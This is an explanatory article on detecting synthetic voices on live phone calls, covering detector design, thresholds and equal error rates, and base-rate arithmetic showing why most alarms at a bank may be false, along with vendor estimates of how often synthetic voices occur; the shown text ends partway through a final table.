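# False alarms and base rates in detecting synthetic speech on live phone calls

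## How does a detector decide that a caller's voice is synthetic?

Synthetic-speech detectors automatically classify audio as genuine speech from a live human or as synthetic speech. Speech is synthetic if a machine produced or altered it, whether or not it imitates a real person. Research on detection developed around voice biometrics, systems that verify customers' identities by their voices. Since 2015, a series of public contests named ASVspoof has given researchers common recordings on which to compare their software. Banks, contact centres, phone companies and handset makers now run detectors on phone calls, or plan to. Nearly everyone on those calls is human, so the mistakes mostly affect ordinary callers.

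### From the caller's phone to the agent

When a customer calls a bank from a mobile phone, the phone converts the voice into digital data, and a codec compresses the data for transmission and rebuilds the speech at the other end. The mobile operator carries the call through its IP Multimedia Subsystem, the part of a 4G or 5G network that sets up voice calls and handles their audio, and passes it to the bank. An automated menu usually answers first, and a human agent picks up later. A fraudster can use software to feed synthetic speech straight into the line instead of playing it through a loudspeaker held to a phone. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest track that assumes this direct feed.

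Detectors can analyse the audio at several points along the call's path. The obvious one is the bank's own phone system. Pindrop, which sells voice security to contact centres, offers a detector that works in the automated menu or on the agent's line and updates its score every two seconds. Detectors can also run in the telephone network, though this approach is less mature. *Deepfake voice detection in telecom networks* (Kiernan, Skiba and Bergstrand, 2026), an article for the equipment maker Ericsson, describes a concept for running low-compute checks on every call inside the operator's core, such as measuring how much the background noise varies, and reserving heavier analysis for unusual calls. A commercial network service from Ribbon Communications is not much further along, with the first customer laboratory trials due in the first quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Ribbon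 brings out network-level Call Trust Deepfake Detection*.

A detector on the handset checks the voice at the other end of the line, so it protects a customer called by a criminal but not a bank that receives such a call. The Korean operator LG Uplus has built one into its calling app, ixi-O. The audio never leaves the phone, according to *Real-time On-device Vishing Detection and Anti-DeepVoice Protection* (2025), a case study from GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body. The detector needs about five seconds of speech before it can show a pop-up warning, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Catching Voice Phishing in Just 5 Seconds... LG Uplus Commercializes 'Anti-DeepVoice'*. LG Uplus trained it on roughly 3,000 hours of audio from about two million calls, an average of just over five seconds per call.

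### Kinds of synthetic speech

Text-to-speech software converts written text into speech. King (2025), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, describes the usual commercial system as having three stages. A front end works out how to pronounce the text, so that "£1.99" becomes "one pound ninety nine". An acoustic model then predicts what the speech should sound like, and a waveform generator turns that prediction into audio.

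Voice conversion software takes a person's speech, rather than text, and outputs it in someone else's voice. A caller's voice may therefore be synthetic even when a live person is choosing every word.

Voice cloning means making a synthetic version of a particular person's voice from a fairly small amount of their speech. Many current systems need only a short sample, without retraining. King thinks the term probably comes from work that gave synthetic voices to people with motor neurone disease. Software can also replace a few words in a recording of genuine speech.

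The differences between these methods matter less to a detector than one might expect. Text-to-speech and voice conversion now share most of their techniques, and in King's judgement the best current detectors essentially pick up low-level artefacts, small irregularities that the generator leaves in the waveform. Neural codecs compress speech with the same sort of network that many voice generators use as their last stage, so a human voice that has passed through one can carry similar traces. Such speech is still genuine, since a live human spoke it, but the traces make it hard to label in training data. *How to Label Resynthesized Audio*, a 2026 paper, addresses this problem.

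### Synthetic, impersonating, fraudulent

A detector tests only whether a machine made the sound, whereas speaker verification tests whether the voice belongs to the person the caller claims to be. Verification software converts a voice to a list of numbers, compares it with the list stored when the customer enrolled, and accepts the caller if the two are close enough. A good clone passes because it is made to match the customer's voice. The verification system that the ASVspoof 5 organisers used had an error rate of about 5% when distinguishing enrolled speakers from human impostors, and Wang and colleagues found much higher error rates when the impostors were synthetic.

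Fraud depends on what the caller is trying to do, and neither test measures that. Someone who has lost their speech may honestly ring their bank using a clone of their old voice, while a criminal may talk to the agent in their own voice. Most of the synthetic callers that Pindrop has described from its own monitoring used a basic artificial voice to map a bank's automated menu and gather account information, after which a human fraudster rang the agent. A detector on the agent's line alone would have correctly classified that fraudster's voice as genuine.

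Vendors therefore sell separate tools. Biometric Update's *Zoom expands Pindrop deepfake detection to customer service* lists a synthetic-voice detector, a voice authentication product and a fraud-risk product for the same contact-centre platform. The Asia Business Daily reports that the Korean operator KT combines synthetic-voice detection, speaker recognition and analysis of the conversation's content in a single app, Whowho. An alarm from such an app is ambiguous unless the screen shows which test triggered it.

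### From a few seconds of audio to an alarm

According to King, all current detectors consist of a feature extractor and a classifier. A common pairing is XLS-R, a large speech model that extracts the features, and AASIST, a smaller network that classifies them. *RTCFake* (2026), a study of synthetic speech sent through real-time calling services, uses this pair as a state-of-the-art detector.

A detector takes a short audio clip as input. *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* (2026) describes training an XLS-R-based detector on four-second clips, with shorter recordings looped to fill the time. *CLRM* (2026) presents another XLS-R-based detector, which uses 64,600 samples at 16,000 per second, also about four seconds. Many phone calls arrive at only 8,000 samples per second, so the software has to convert them to the higher rate. This adds samples but doesn't restore the high frequencies that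 the line removed.

Features are measurements that make the relevant differences easier to find than in the raw samples. For years engineers designed them by hand. The most important in this field, constant-Q cepstral coefficients, summarise how the energy in each short stretch of sound is spread across low and high frequencies. King suspects that hand-made features remain useful because their designers had genuine speech in mind, without fitting them to any particular kind of fake.

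XLS-R instead learned its features from 436,000 hours of unlabelled speech in many languages, according to *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026). It was trained to pick the true content of a masked stretch of speech from a set of decoys, a task that did not involve fakes. For a four-second clip, the model outputs about 200 lists of 1,024 numbers, one list for every fiftieth of a second. Developers often then fine-tune it by continuing its training on clips labelled genuine or synthetic until the features respond to traces of synthesis.

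AASIST represents these features as connected points, some standing for moments in the clip and others for components of the sound. It learns how much weight to give each connection, so an odd relation between two points can count even if neither is odd alone. Other classifiers are simpler. The one in *Why Do You Say It Like That?* (2026) runs a small network along the clip and averages the result over time. Both kinds learn whatever separates the real training clips from the synthetic ones, without a preset description of what a synthetic voice sounds like.

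The detector's last layer typically produces two numbers, one for each class. Subtracting the genuine number from the synthetic one gives a single score *s*, which the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)) converts to a value between 0 and 1. This value depends on the mixture of clips in training and on how the developers weighted them, so it may not be the probability that a caller is synthetic. The ASVspoof 5 training set, for example, holds 163,560 synthetic clips and 18,797 genuine ones, nearly nine to one, whereas most callers to a bank are genuine.

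Without calibration, a score of 0.9 means only that the clip ranks above one that scored 0.8. Calibration uses labelled data to adjust scores so that they can be read as probabilities or likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a result is if the voice is synthetic than if it is genuine. ASVspoof 5 encouraged entrants to submit scores that could be read this way but did not require it.

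Finally, someone has to pick a threshold, the score at which the detector raises an alarm. Kiernan and colleagues prefer to pass the score as a degree of confidence to other systems, which weigh it. This postpones the choice of a threshold but doesn't remove it, because something still has to determine whether the caller gets a warning, an extra check or neither.

### Two errors and one threshold

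A detector's false alarm rate is the share of genuine speech that it flags as synthetic, and its detection rate is the share of synthetic speech that it flags. Both rates can be measured per clip or per call. The difference is large, because a five-minute call scored every two seconds yields 150 scores, each with a chance of a false alarm.

The base rate, which is the share of screened calls in which the caller's voice is synthetic, depends on who is calling. So does precision, the share of alarms that are correct.

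An invented example with ten clips, five synthetic and five genuine, shows how the threshold works. A higher score means the detector rates the clip as more likely to be synthetic.

| Clip | Voice | Score | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | synthetic | 0.97 | alarm | alarm | alarm |
| B | synthetic | 0.91 | alarm | alarm | alarm |
| C | synthetic | 0.84 | alarm | alarm | alarm |
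| D | genuine | 0.72 | – | false alarm | false alarm |
| E | synthetic | 0.66 | – | alarm | alarm |
| F | genuine | 0.41 | – | – | false alarm |
| G | synthetic | 0.35 | – | – | alarm |
| H | genuine | 0.22 | – | – | – |
| I | genuine | 0.10 | – | – | – |
| J | genuine | 0.04 | – | – | – |
| | | Detection rate | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| | | False alarm rate | 0% | 20% | 40% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the detector flags no humans but misses two of the five synthetic clips, E and G. Lowering the threshold to 0.50 catches E but also flags D, a human clip. Lowering it far enough to catch G flags a second human. A threshold of 0.70 is worse than 0.80 because it flags D without catching any more synthetic clips. No threshold gets all ten clips right, because the scores of the two groups overlap. King regards some mislabelling of genuine speech as inevitable with every current detector.

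The equal error rate, or EER, is the error rate at the threshold where a detector flags genuine clips as often as it misses synthetic ones. In the table that happens at 0.50, where the detector flags one genuine clip in five and misses one synthetic clip in five, so the EER is 20%. (Any threshold between 0.41 and 0.66 gives the same result here; with thousands of clips the range shrinks almost to a point.) Researchers like the EER because it summarizes a detector in one number without requiring them to choose a threshold. But they can calculate it only from clips already labeled genuine or synthetic, and a bank has no such labels for its incoming calls. A bank also might not want to use the EER threshold. Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues (2018) objected in *t-DCF* that the EER's operating point suits user authentication badly.

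At a threshold of 0.50, four of the five alarms are correct, so precision is 80%. It is that high only because half of the ten clips are synthetic. With the same detector and threshold, precision falls as synthetic callers become rarer.

### The reversed names in ASVspoof papers

Anyone who goes from this table to the research literature will meet the same words with their meanings swapped. The ASVspoof contests grew out of speaker verification, where the system's job is to admit the right person. Turning away a genuine speaker is therefore a "miss", and letting a fake through is a "false alarm". The evaluation plan *ASVspoof 2021* (2021) gives the counting rule:

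- "miss" rate = genuine clips scoring at or below the threshold, divided by all genuine clips
- "false alarm" rate = synthetic clips scoring above the threshold, divided by all synthetic clips

The scores are also reversed, so a high score indicates genuine speech. Subtracting each score from 1 converts the table to this form. Clip D, the human voice flagged as synthetic, then has a score of 0.28 and counts as a "miss" at a threshold of 0.50, while the synthetic clip G has 0.65 and counts as a "false alarm". *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026) still uses this convention, but papers differ on the direction of the scores, and *CLRM* codes synthetic speech as the positive class.

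The EER is the same under either naming because it is the point where the two error rates are equal. Other figures need translating. In an ASVspoof paper, a "false alarm rate" of 1% means that the detector accepts one synthetic clip in a hundred as genuine, and the "miss rate" is the share of genuine callers it wrongly flags.

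## If an alarm sounds, how likely is the caller to be synthetic?

Suppose a bank screens a million calls, and one caller in a thousand has a synthetic voice, a rate chosen to make the arithmetic easy. The bank's detector raises an alarm on 99% of calls with a synthetic voice and 1% of calls with a real one. Pindrop's chief product officer has claimed about the same performance for the company's detector, according to Biometric Update.

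There are 1,000 synthetic callers and 999,000 genuine ones. The detector flags 990 of the synthetic callers and 1% of the genuine ones, or 9,990. The bank gets 10,980 alarms, so the probability that a flagged caller is synthetic (the detector's precision) is 990/10,980, or about 9%.

The absence of an alarm is much better evidence than an alarm. Of the 989,020 calls that raise no alarm, only ten have a synthetic caller, about one in 99,000. A vendor can therefore truthfully promise that very few synthetic voices will get past the detector, even though most of the bank's alarms will be false.

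If half of all callers were synthetic, the detector would flag 495,000 synthetic callers and 5,000 genuine ones, so 99% of its alarms would be correct. Test sets often have this balance. In Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, which ranks commercial and open-source detectors, half of the 4,524 clips are synthetic, so a detector that flags every clip scores 50% for accuracy. On the bank's million calls, a detector that flagged every call would be 0.1% accurate, while one that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate.

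### The formula

The calculation works for any detector and any stream of calls. Let *b* be the base rate, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false alarm rate. Among *N* calls, the detector raises *N* × *b* × *D* correct alarms and *N* × (1 − *b*) × *F* false ones. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of both, and *N* cancels:

precision = *bD* / (*bD* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

This formula, Bayes' rule, converts the probability of an alarm given a synthetic voice, which a laboratory can measure, into the probability of a synthetic voice given an alarm, which the bank wants to know. The second probability depends on *b*, which can't be determined from the detector's properties. The table applies the formula to a million calls, with a detection rate of 99% throughout.

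| Base rate | Correct alarms | False alarms (rate 1%) | Precision | False alarms (rate 0.1%) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,500 | 9,500 | 84% | 950 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 9% | 999 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% | 1,000 | 9% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes from row to row, because nearly all callers are genuine in every row, while the number of correct alarms falls five-hundredfold. A bank could therefore find its detector's alarms very reliable during a wave of automated calls and almost worthless a month later, with the same software.

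Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, point out that the area under the ROC curve (AUC), a common summary of detector quality, does not change with the base rate. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen synthetic clip scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. The equal error rate does not depend on the base rate either.

A bank doesn't know its base rate exactly, but it can count its alarms. Correct alarms can't outnumber synthetic callers, so precision can't exceed the base rate divided by the share of calls that raise an alarm. If a bank estimates that one caller in a thousand is synthetic, and one call in a hundred raises an alarm, it can conclude without reviewing any calls that at least nine in ten alarms are false.

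### The same rule in odds

Odds make the role of the detector easier to see. Before any alarm, the odds that the bank's next caller is synthetic are 1 to 999. An alarm multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which for an alarm is the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate:

odds after the alarm = odds before × *D*/*F*

Here *D*/*F* is 0.99/0.01, or 99, so the odds that the caller is synthetic become 99 to 999, or roughly 1 to 10, which matches the 9% found by counting. An alarm from this detector is strong evidence, since it makes a synthetic voice about ninety times more probable, but the initial probability was so low that the caller is still more likely to be human.

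Further evidence multiplies the odds again if it is independent of the first test. A second test with a likelihood ratio of 99 would bring them to 9,801 to 999, a probability of about 91%. Running the same detector twice on the same person would raise the odds much less, since whatever made a human voice look synthetic the first time would probably do so again.

The ratio of 99 is also an average over all alarms. A score just above the threshold is weaker evidence than one far above it, and a calibrated detector can preserve that difference by reporting a likelihood ratio for each call instead of only an alarm. At this bank, a call with a ratio of 20 has a 2% chance of being synthetic, and one with a ratio of 10,000 has a 91% chance. But a ratio of 10,000 means that genuine callers almost never get such a score, and confirming that requires testing enough of them.

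### Which error to reduce

If the bank's supplier raised the detection rate from 99% to 100%, the detector would catch the ten synthetic callers it now misses, and precision would rise from 9.0% to 9.1%. Halving the false alarm rate to 0.5% would raise precision to 17%, and cutting it to 0.1% would raise precision to 50%.

The likelihood ratio, *D*/*F*, explains the difference. Raising the detection rate *D* from 99% to 100% multiplies the ratio by only 1.01, whereas the false-alarm rate *F* can still fall by a factor of ten or a hundred, which would raise the ratio by the same factor. Lowering the detection rate slightly also does little harm to precision. In a worked example by Ho and colleagues, a defence that stops 90% of attacks and disturbs 1% of legitimate interactions has a precision of 8.3% when one interaction in a thousand is an attack.

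It can even be worth missing many more synthetic callers to reduce false alarms. Suppose a higher threshold cut the detection rate to 50% and the false alarm rate to 0.1%. The bank would get 500 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so about a third of its alarms would be correct instead of an eleventh. It would also let through 500 synthetic callers instead of ten, and whether that is a good trade depends on more than precision.

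For nine alarms in ten to be correct, there can be at most one false alarm for every nine correct ones. With 990 correct alarms, that allows 110 false ones among 999,000 genuine callers, a false alarm rate of about 0.011%, or one genuine caller in 9,000. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the limit is ten times lower, about 0.0011%.

### How many genuine calls prove a low rate?

Suppose a detector raises no false alarms on *n* genuine calls. Its true false alarm rate, *F*, may still be above zero, because a detector with a low rate can raise none in a short test by luck. If the calls are independent, the chance of no false alarms is (1 − *F*)^*n*. Statisticians usually set the upper bound at the value of *F* where this chance drops to 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − *F*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *F*) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − *F*) is close to −*F* when *F* is small, the bound is about 3/*n*.

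Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this formula to surgeons who report no complications in a series of operations. Iyer (2015), in *Improving Biometric and Forensic Technology*, gives the exact version, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), and considers the shortcut satisfactory for about 30 or more trials.

A tester therefore needs at least 3,000 genuine calls without a false alarm to show that the false alarm rate is below 0.1%, and at least 30,000 to show that it is below 0.01%. A detector whose true rate was exactly 0.01% would average three false alarms in 30,000 calls and would have only a one in twenty chance of producing none. If one false alarm occurs, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of calls, and the tester needs about 47,000 calls in total to show a rate below 0.01%.

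Measuring a false alarm rate takes more data than setting an upper limit on it. A rule of thumb from biometrics, the "rule of 30", requires at least 30 errors for 90% confidence that the true rate lies within 30% of the observed one. At a false alarm rate of 0.01%, getting 30 errors takes about 300,000 genuine calls.

The Podonos test has 2,262 genuine clips. If a detector flagged none of them, that would show only that its false alarm rate was probably below 0.13%, and at that rate its precision in the million-call example would be 43%. No detector has done this so far. Two models from the company Neural Defend led the October 2026 ranking. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), who work for the company, calculate in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* that each model flagged two or three genuine clips. The published false alarm rate is 0.1%, which would give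 50% precision if 1 in 1,000 calls is synthetic. With three errors, however, the upper bound on the rate is 0.34%, which would give 22% precision. The ranking is good evidence that these models beat most of their rivals on this material, but the test has far too few genuine clips for a bank to know whether half or a fifth of its alarms would be correct.

Even 0.13% is optimistic, because the formula assumes independent trials and the clips share speakers. Mansfield and Wayman (2002), in *Biometric Testing Best Practices*, warn that ten samples from each of a hundred people don't give the same certainty as one sample from each of a thousand. The genuine Podonos clips come from three public collections with 110, 1 and 904 speakers, so at most 1,015 people supplied them. If false alarms depended entirely on whose voice it was, the upper bound after a test with no false alarms would be at least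 3/1,015, or about 0.3%. The rate is also per clip, and the clips average less than five seconds, whereas a bank needs a rate for whole calls.

A bank's own traffic is a better source of genuine calls, and labelling it takes less work than it sounds because the bank can count false alarms by investigating only the calls that the detector flags. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and a false alarm rate of 0.01%, 30,000 different callers would produce about 33 alarms, some 30 of them correct, and the bank could call all 33 people back in an afternoon. A false alarm rate of 1% would produce about 330 alarms, but the bank would know after a few hundred incoming calls that the rate was far above 0.01%.

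### The argument in medicine

Medical tests have the same problem. An unsigned 1914 article, *The Law of Chance as Applied to Diagnostic Tests*, describes a hypothetical blood test for polio or meningitis that is correct for 95% of patients who have the disease and 95% of those who don't. If 20 of 1,000 patients with fevers have the disease, the test is positive for 19 of those 20 and for 49 of the other 980, so about 70% of positive results are wrong. The article also describes a rabies test that errs once in a thousand cases. Given to the entire population, it would produce roughly a thousand false diagnoses for each correct one.

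The article also explains that practising doctors had not noticed because they gave the new tests mostly to patients they already suspected of having the disease. If 900 of 1,000 patients are ill, a test that is 90% reliable gives 810 correct positives and only 10 false ones, so the doctor is impressed. A bank that tests a detector on mostly cloned voices will be impressed for the same reason.

People can know about the base-rate problem and still get it wrong. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (Johnson and Tubau, 2015) reviews an experiment in which Casscells and colleagues asked physicians about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test with a 5% false positive rate. The chance that someone who tests positive has the disease is about 2%. Only 18% of the physicians gave that answer, and 45% said 95%. When Cosmides and Tooby gave people an equivalent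 problem in counts (one person in 1,000 is ill, 50 in every 1,000 healthy people test positive), 72% got it right. Success rates vary considerably between studies, but Johnson and Tubau find wide agreement that counts help, partly because they leave less to calculate. An agent's screen that reads "about 1 in 11 of these alerts is correct" should be harder to misread than one that reads "99% accurate".

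Practitioners also tend to start from the wrong base rate. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* reports a survey in which primary care practitioners overestimated the probability of disease by two to ten times, with most of the error present before they saw a test result. Contact-centre staff who have just had training on voice cloning may well overestimate how many callers are synthetic.

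### The argument in computer security

Stefan Axelsson brought the argument into computer security. Intrusion detection systems monitor a network's activity logs for signs of a break-in. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Axelsson argued that their limiting factor was the false alarm rate, contrary to what people in the field had thought. He published a longer journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, in 2000.

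In the example, the computers at a small site with a couple of dozen users write a million log records a day. There are two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records, so 20 in a million records come from intrusions. Even if the system detects every intrusion, its false alarm rate must be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it detects only 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms are still real. But if it detects every intrusion with a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only around 2% of its alarms are real, with about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones.

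Axelsson then compared this requirement with published test results. Systems that looked for unusual behaviour had false alarm rates several orders of magnitude too high. Some that looked for the signatures of known attacks came close to meeting the requirement, though it was unclear whether they would do so outside the tests.

Axelsson's numbers don't carry over directly to phone calls, since a log record is a much smaller unit than a call and the assumed base rate is fifty times lower than the bank's. The evidence on how people respond to false alarms does carry over. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff and relied on research into the operators of power stations, paper mills and ships. It suggested that most operators would have lost faith in a device by the time half of its alarms were false, and at the bank ten in eleven alarms are false.

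### When most alarms can be wrong

A precision of 9% may be acceptable if alarms are easy to follow up. The detector flags 10,980 of a million calls, including 990 of the 1,000 synthetic ones. If a step-up check, such as a code sent to the customer's registered phone, can establish who is really calling, the detector only has to select who gets that check. *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) recommends roughly this role, in which detectors trigger secondary checks and never act as the main gate for high-stakes decisions. Ho and colleagues likewise think that more false alarms may be justified when an alarm prompts a callback before a large transfer than when it blocks a routine call.

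The reply is right within limits. The bank carries out 1/precision checks for every synthetic caller it catches, or about 11 in the main example. If a check takes two minutes, that is 22 minutes of work per catch and 366 hours over the million calls. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, each catch takes 102 checks and nearly three and a half hours. Some synthetic callers won't be committing fraud, so each fraud stopped takes even more work. If the bank instead responds to an alarm by hanging up or freezing the account, the reply no longer holds, because 9,990 genuine customers would be cut off or locked out of their accounts.

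A bank can make its alarms more likely to be right by checking only the calls where a fraud would do serious damage, as Ho and colleagues suggest. If one in a hundred callers who ask for a large transfer were synthetic, half the alarms from the same detector would be for synthetic callers. This works only if synthetic voices are more common among those callers. Pindrop has described artificial voices that map automated menus and never ask for a transfer, so a bank with this policy would not check them.

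The reply also assumes that somebody follows up on the alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every alarm is expensive when most are false, but ignoring them makes the system useless. Agents who have discretion, and who have learned that ten in eleven flagged callers are human, will be tempted to skip the check and let the synthetic caller through. If the phone system sends the code automatically whenever the score crosses the threshold, it matters much less whether the agent trusts the alarm.

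## How common are synthetic voices on real calls?

A bank needs its base rate, the share of its calls that use a synthetic voice, to work out how many of its alarms will be correct. The figure it is most likely to find covers fraud of every kind, and most phone fraudsters seem to use their own voices. In 2024 the industry's usual figure was one fraudulent call in 730, a forecast for the end of that year that BetaNews' *Deepfakes pose growing fraud risk to contact centers* took from a Pindrop report.

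In Pindrop's data for 2024, about 1 in 600 calls were fraudulent, about 1 in 300 had a synthetic voice, and very roughly 1 in 67,000 were fraudulent and had a synthetic voice. These three shares are easy to confuse. Nearly all the published numbers come from companies that sell detectors. No phone company, bank, regulator or central bank seems to have published an independent count.

### Fraudulent calls

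The forecast was too low. Pindrop's *Voice Intelligence and Security Report* (2025) gives a fraud rate of 1 in 599 calls for 2024, up from 1 in 756 in 2023 and 1 in 1,199 in 2021, based on calls to 79 of its own customers. Pindrop describes the fraud cases as "confirmed", presumably because a customer's fraud team investigated them afterwards. The true rate is higher because undiscovered frauds aren't counted. Pindrop sells fraud detection and gains from alarming numbers, but an investigated case is much firmer evidence than a detector's score, and this is the best supported of the three shares.

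The rate of fraudulent calls varied widely by industry. It was one in 127 for retailers, one in 650 for banks, one in 1,145 for credit unions, one in 2,233 for brokerages and one in 4,359 for insurers. About a tenth of the fraud calls came from real account holders misrepresenting themselves, which no voice test would detect.

Public bodies count complaints instead of calls. According to PPC Land, 22,364 of the 1,008,597 complaints that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received in 2025 referred to AI, about 2.2%. These complaints cover every channel, and the AI label depends on what victims believed or noticed. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the bureau thinks the number may be too low. In Britain, City of London Police describe reports from victims who believe that criminals cloned their voices to pass telephone banking security,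 though investment fraud accounts for the largest share of the AI-related reports. The trade body UK Finance found that 17% of authorised push payment frauds, in which criminals trick people into sending money, began over telecoms networks, according to Verafin's *Fraud Remains a National Security Threat as Criminals Steal Almost £1.3 Billion* (2026). That figure includes frauds that didn't involve a synthetic voice. None of these figures is measured against the number of ordinary calls, so a bank can't convert them into a base rate.

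### Calls with a machine voice

Pindrop also ran its detector on 130 million calls in 2024. It flagged 0.94% of them, or 1 in 106, as "non-live", meaning either a replayed recording (0.61%) or a synthetic voice (0.33%). The labels came from the detector itself, and Pindrop acknowledges that a television or radio in the background could cause some of the replay detections.

The 0.33% figure is the closest to a base rate, but the report dates it to the fourth quarter in one place and to the whole year in another. The whole year is more likely, because 0.33% and 0.61% add up to the annual non-live rate of 0.94%, while the fourth-quarter rate was 2.11%.

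The less specific number has been quoted more widely. In the November 2025 Business Wire release announcing Pindrop's partnership with the British operator BT, a Pindrop executive said that 1 in 106 calls already showed signs of deepfake activity. Two-thirds of those flags were for replays.

A more recent and much higher figure comes from Reality Defender, which sells call-screening software. In *Agentic AI bots aren't the enemy*, Male (2026) puts AI bots at 3–5% of inbound calls across the company's deployments and considers most of them legitimate. Male doesn't explain how the company counted the bots. Some bots press keys instead of speaking, so the share of calls with synthetic speech could be lower than the share with bots.

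### Calls that are both

Machine voices, synthetic or replayed, accounted for 0.90% of the frauds that Pindrop's customers confirmed in 2024. Multiplying this by the fraud rate of 1 in 599 calls gives about 1 call in 67,000. For the last quarter of 2024, when the share reached 1.95%, the same method gives about 1 in 31,000. The report also includes a figure of seven deepfake attacks a day by the end of a two-year period with more than 1.2 billion calls, or about 1.6 million a day, which gives a lower estimate of about 1 in 230,000.

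The estimate depends far more on how broadly synthetic voices are defined than on the choice of method. Pindrop examined 4,215 confirmed fraud calls to nine financial institutions and found signs of voice manipulation in 952 of them, or 23%. The company counted apps that change a speaker's pitch or tone during the call, along with cloning, text-to-speech and replay. At that rate, 1 call in 2,700 would be a fraud with a manipulated voice. This figure doesn't show whether a detector trained on clones would flag a caller who has shifted his pitch.

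In 2024, Pindrop's detector flagged 0.94% of all calls as non-live, and machine voices turned up in 0.90% of frauds. In the fourth quarter, the figures were 2.11% and 1.95%. Pindrop doesn't make this comparison, but machine voices were no more common among known frauds than among calls in general, so a non-live flag gave almost no evidence of fraud. The comparison is rough, since the quarterly fraud figures cover only the part of a call that an agent handled, and a fraud that succeeds with a good clone may never be discovered. Even so, it counts against the habit of treating the non-live rate as a rate of attacks.

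### Growth without a starting level

Since then, Pindrop has mostly published growth rates. Pindrop's *The Year Trust Broke* (2026) reports that AI fraud rose by 1,210% in 2025, but doesn't give the number of cases before or after the rise. A spokesperson told CIO Dive that the figure comes from internal fraud data on more than 50 major US customers. A rise of 1,210% multiplies the starting number by 13.1, so a rate of 1 call in 67,000 would become about 1 in 5,100, and a rate of 1 in 1,000 would become about 1 in 76.

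The percentage also depends on what Pindrop compares. For 2024 alone, it has published rises of 1,300%, 880% and 680%. The 1,300% is the increase from one attack every two days to seven a day. The 680%, which Pindrop calls a year-over-year rise in deepfake activity, seems to compare the whole year's non-live rate of 0.94% with the first quarter's 0.12%. The 880% matches neither calculation.

IT Business Net's *Deepfakes Are Hitting the Enterprise, but 90% Lack Purpose-Built Defenses* (2026), which carries a Pindrop press release, gives the latest figure, a 1,680% rise in AI-driven attacks between the last quarter of 2024 and June 2026. If this rise and the 1,210% rise start from the same level, attacks were 13.1 times that level in December 2025 and 17.8 times in June 2026. They would have grown by about 36% in the last six months, much more slowly than in the period up to December 2025.

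This percentage at least has a starting level. If "AI-driven attacks" are the same thing as the machine-voice frauds of the 2025 report, and call volumes have held steady, multiplying by 17.8 would take the rate from 1 in 230,000 calls to about 1 in 13,000 by mid-2026, or from 1 in 31,000 to about 1 in 1,700.

That assumption is shaky, because Pindrop now appears to count more things as AI. The company attributes more than half of all fraud at one US healthcare provider to bots, and counts over 15,000 bot calls there since the summer of 2025. Its researchers found no text-to-speech artefacts in those calls, and inferred that the callers were bots from "programming-style" commands and the speed of the interaction. A synthetic-speech detector might flag none of them. Biometric Update later reported the finding as more than half of fraud attempts in healthcare contact centres, although it came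 from a single provider.

Survey results are hard to convert into a rate per call. In the September press release, 74% of 250 security leaders at large US companies said they had encountered or suspected a deepfake attack in the past year. That figure counts companies, so a firm that suspected one call in ten million counts the same as a firm that gets a deepfake call every hour. The attacks could also have come by video.

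### Callers with honest reasons to use a machine

McConvey (2026) warns in *The agentic caller always rings at scale* that AI callers acting for ordinary customers can distort a contact centre's fraud figures. Consumer products now make such calls. Grok Bot, for example, phones businesses for paying subscribers, works through the menus, waits on hold, negotiates bills and books appointments (PYMNTS, *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook*, 2026). It calls from temporary numbers, so a bank can't recognise the customer by phone number either.

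Businesses also use AI callers. Brinsmead, in *The Hidden Efficiency Cost of Agentic AI Callers*, lists confirming eligibility and validating account information among their tasks. Pindrop describes clinics that use AI agents to check patients' insurance, and patients who use AI to translate during a call.

An executive at Salesforce expects personal AI agents to add more calls to contact centres than they remove. Rijo (2026), in *Salesforce says personal AI agents will add call center traffic*, notes that the forecast has no survey or call data behind it and that Salesforce sells AI agents to answer the extra calls. An increase is still plausible, because an agent told to watch a late parcel can ring every few hours until it ships, whereas a person checks once. A few users could therefore produce many synthetic calls.

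Other callers use live voice conversion, which changes the pitch, timbre or accent of their own voice as they talk. Respeecher makes tools of this kind. Pindrop mentions the technology's uses in dubbing and gaming, and lists privacy and disability among the legitimate reasons for using a synthetic voice. If a bank's contact centre used accent conversion for its agents, a detector on a customer's phone could flag the bank's genuine calls as synthetic.

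As these callers become more common, they affect an alarm in two opposite ways. Suppose the bank with a million calls has 1,000 synthetic callers, 300 of them fraudsters, and a detector with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate. AI agents then replace 20,000 of the human callers.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic callers | 1,000 | 21,000 |
| Alarms | 10,980 | 30,580 |
| Alarms for a synthetic voice | 9% | 68% |
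| Alarms for a fraudster with a synthetic voice | 2.7% | 1.0% |

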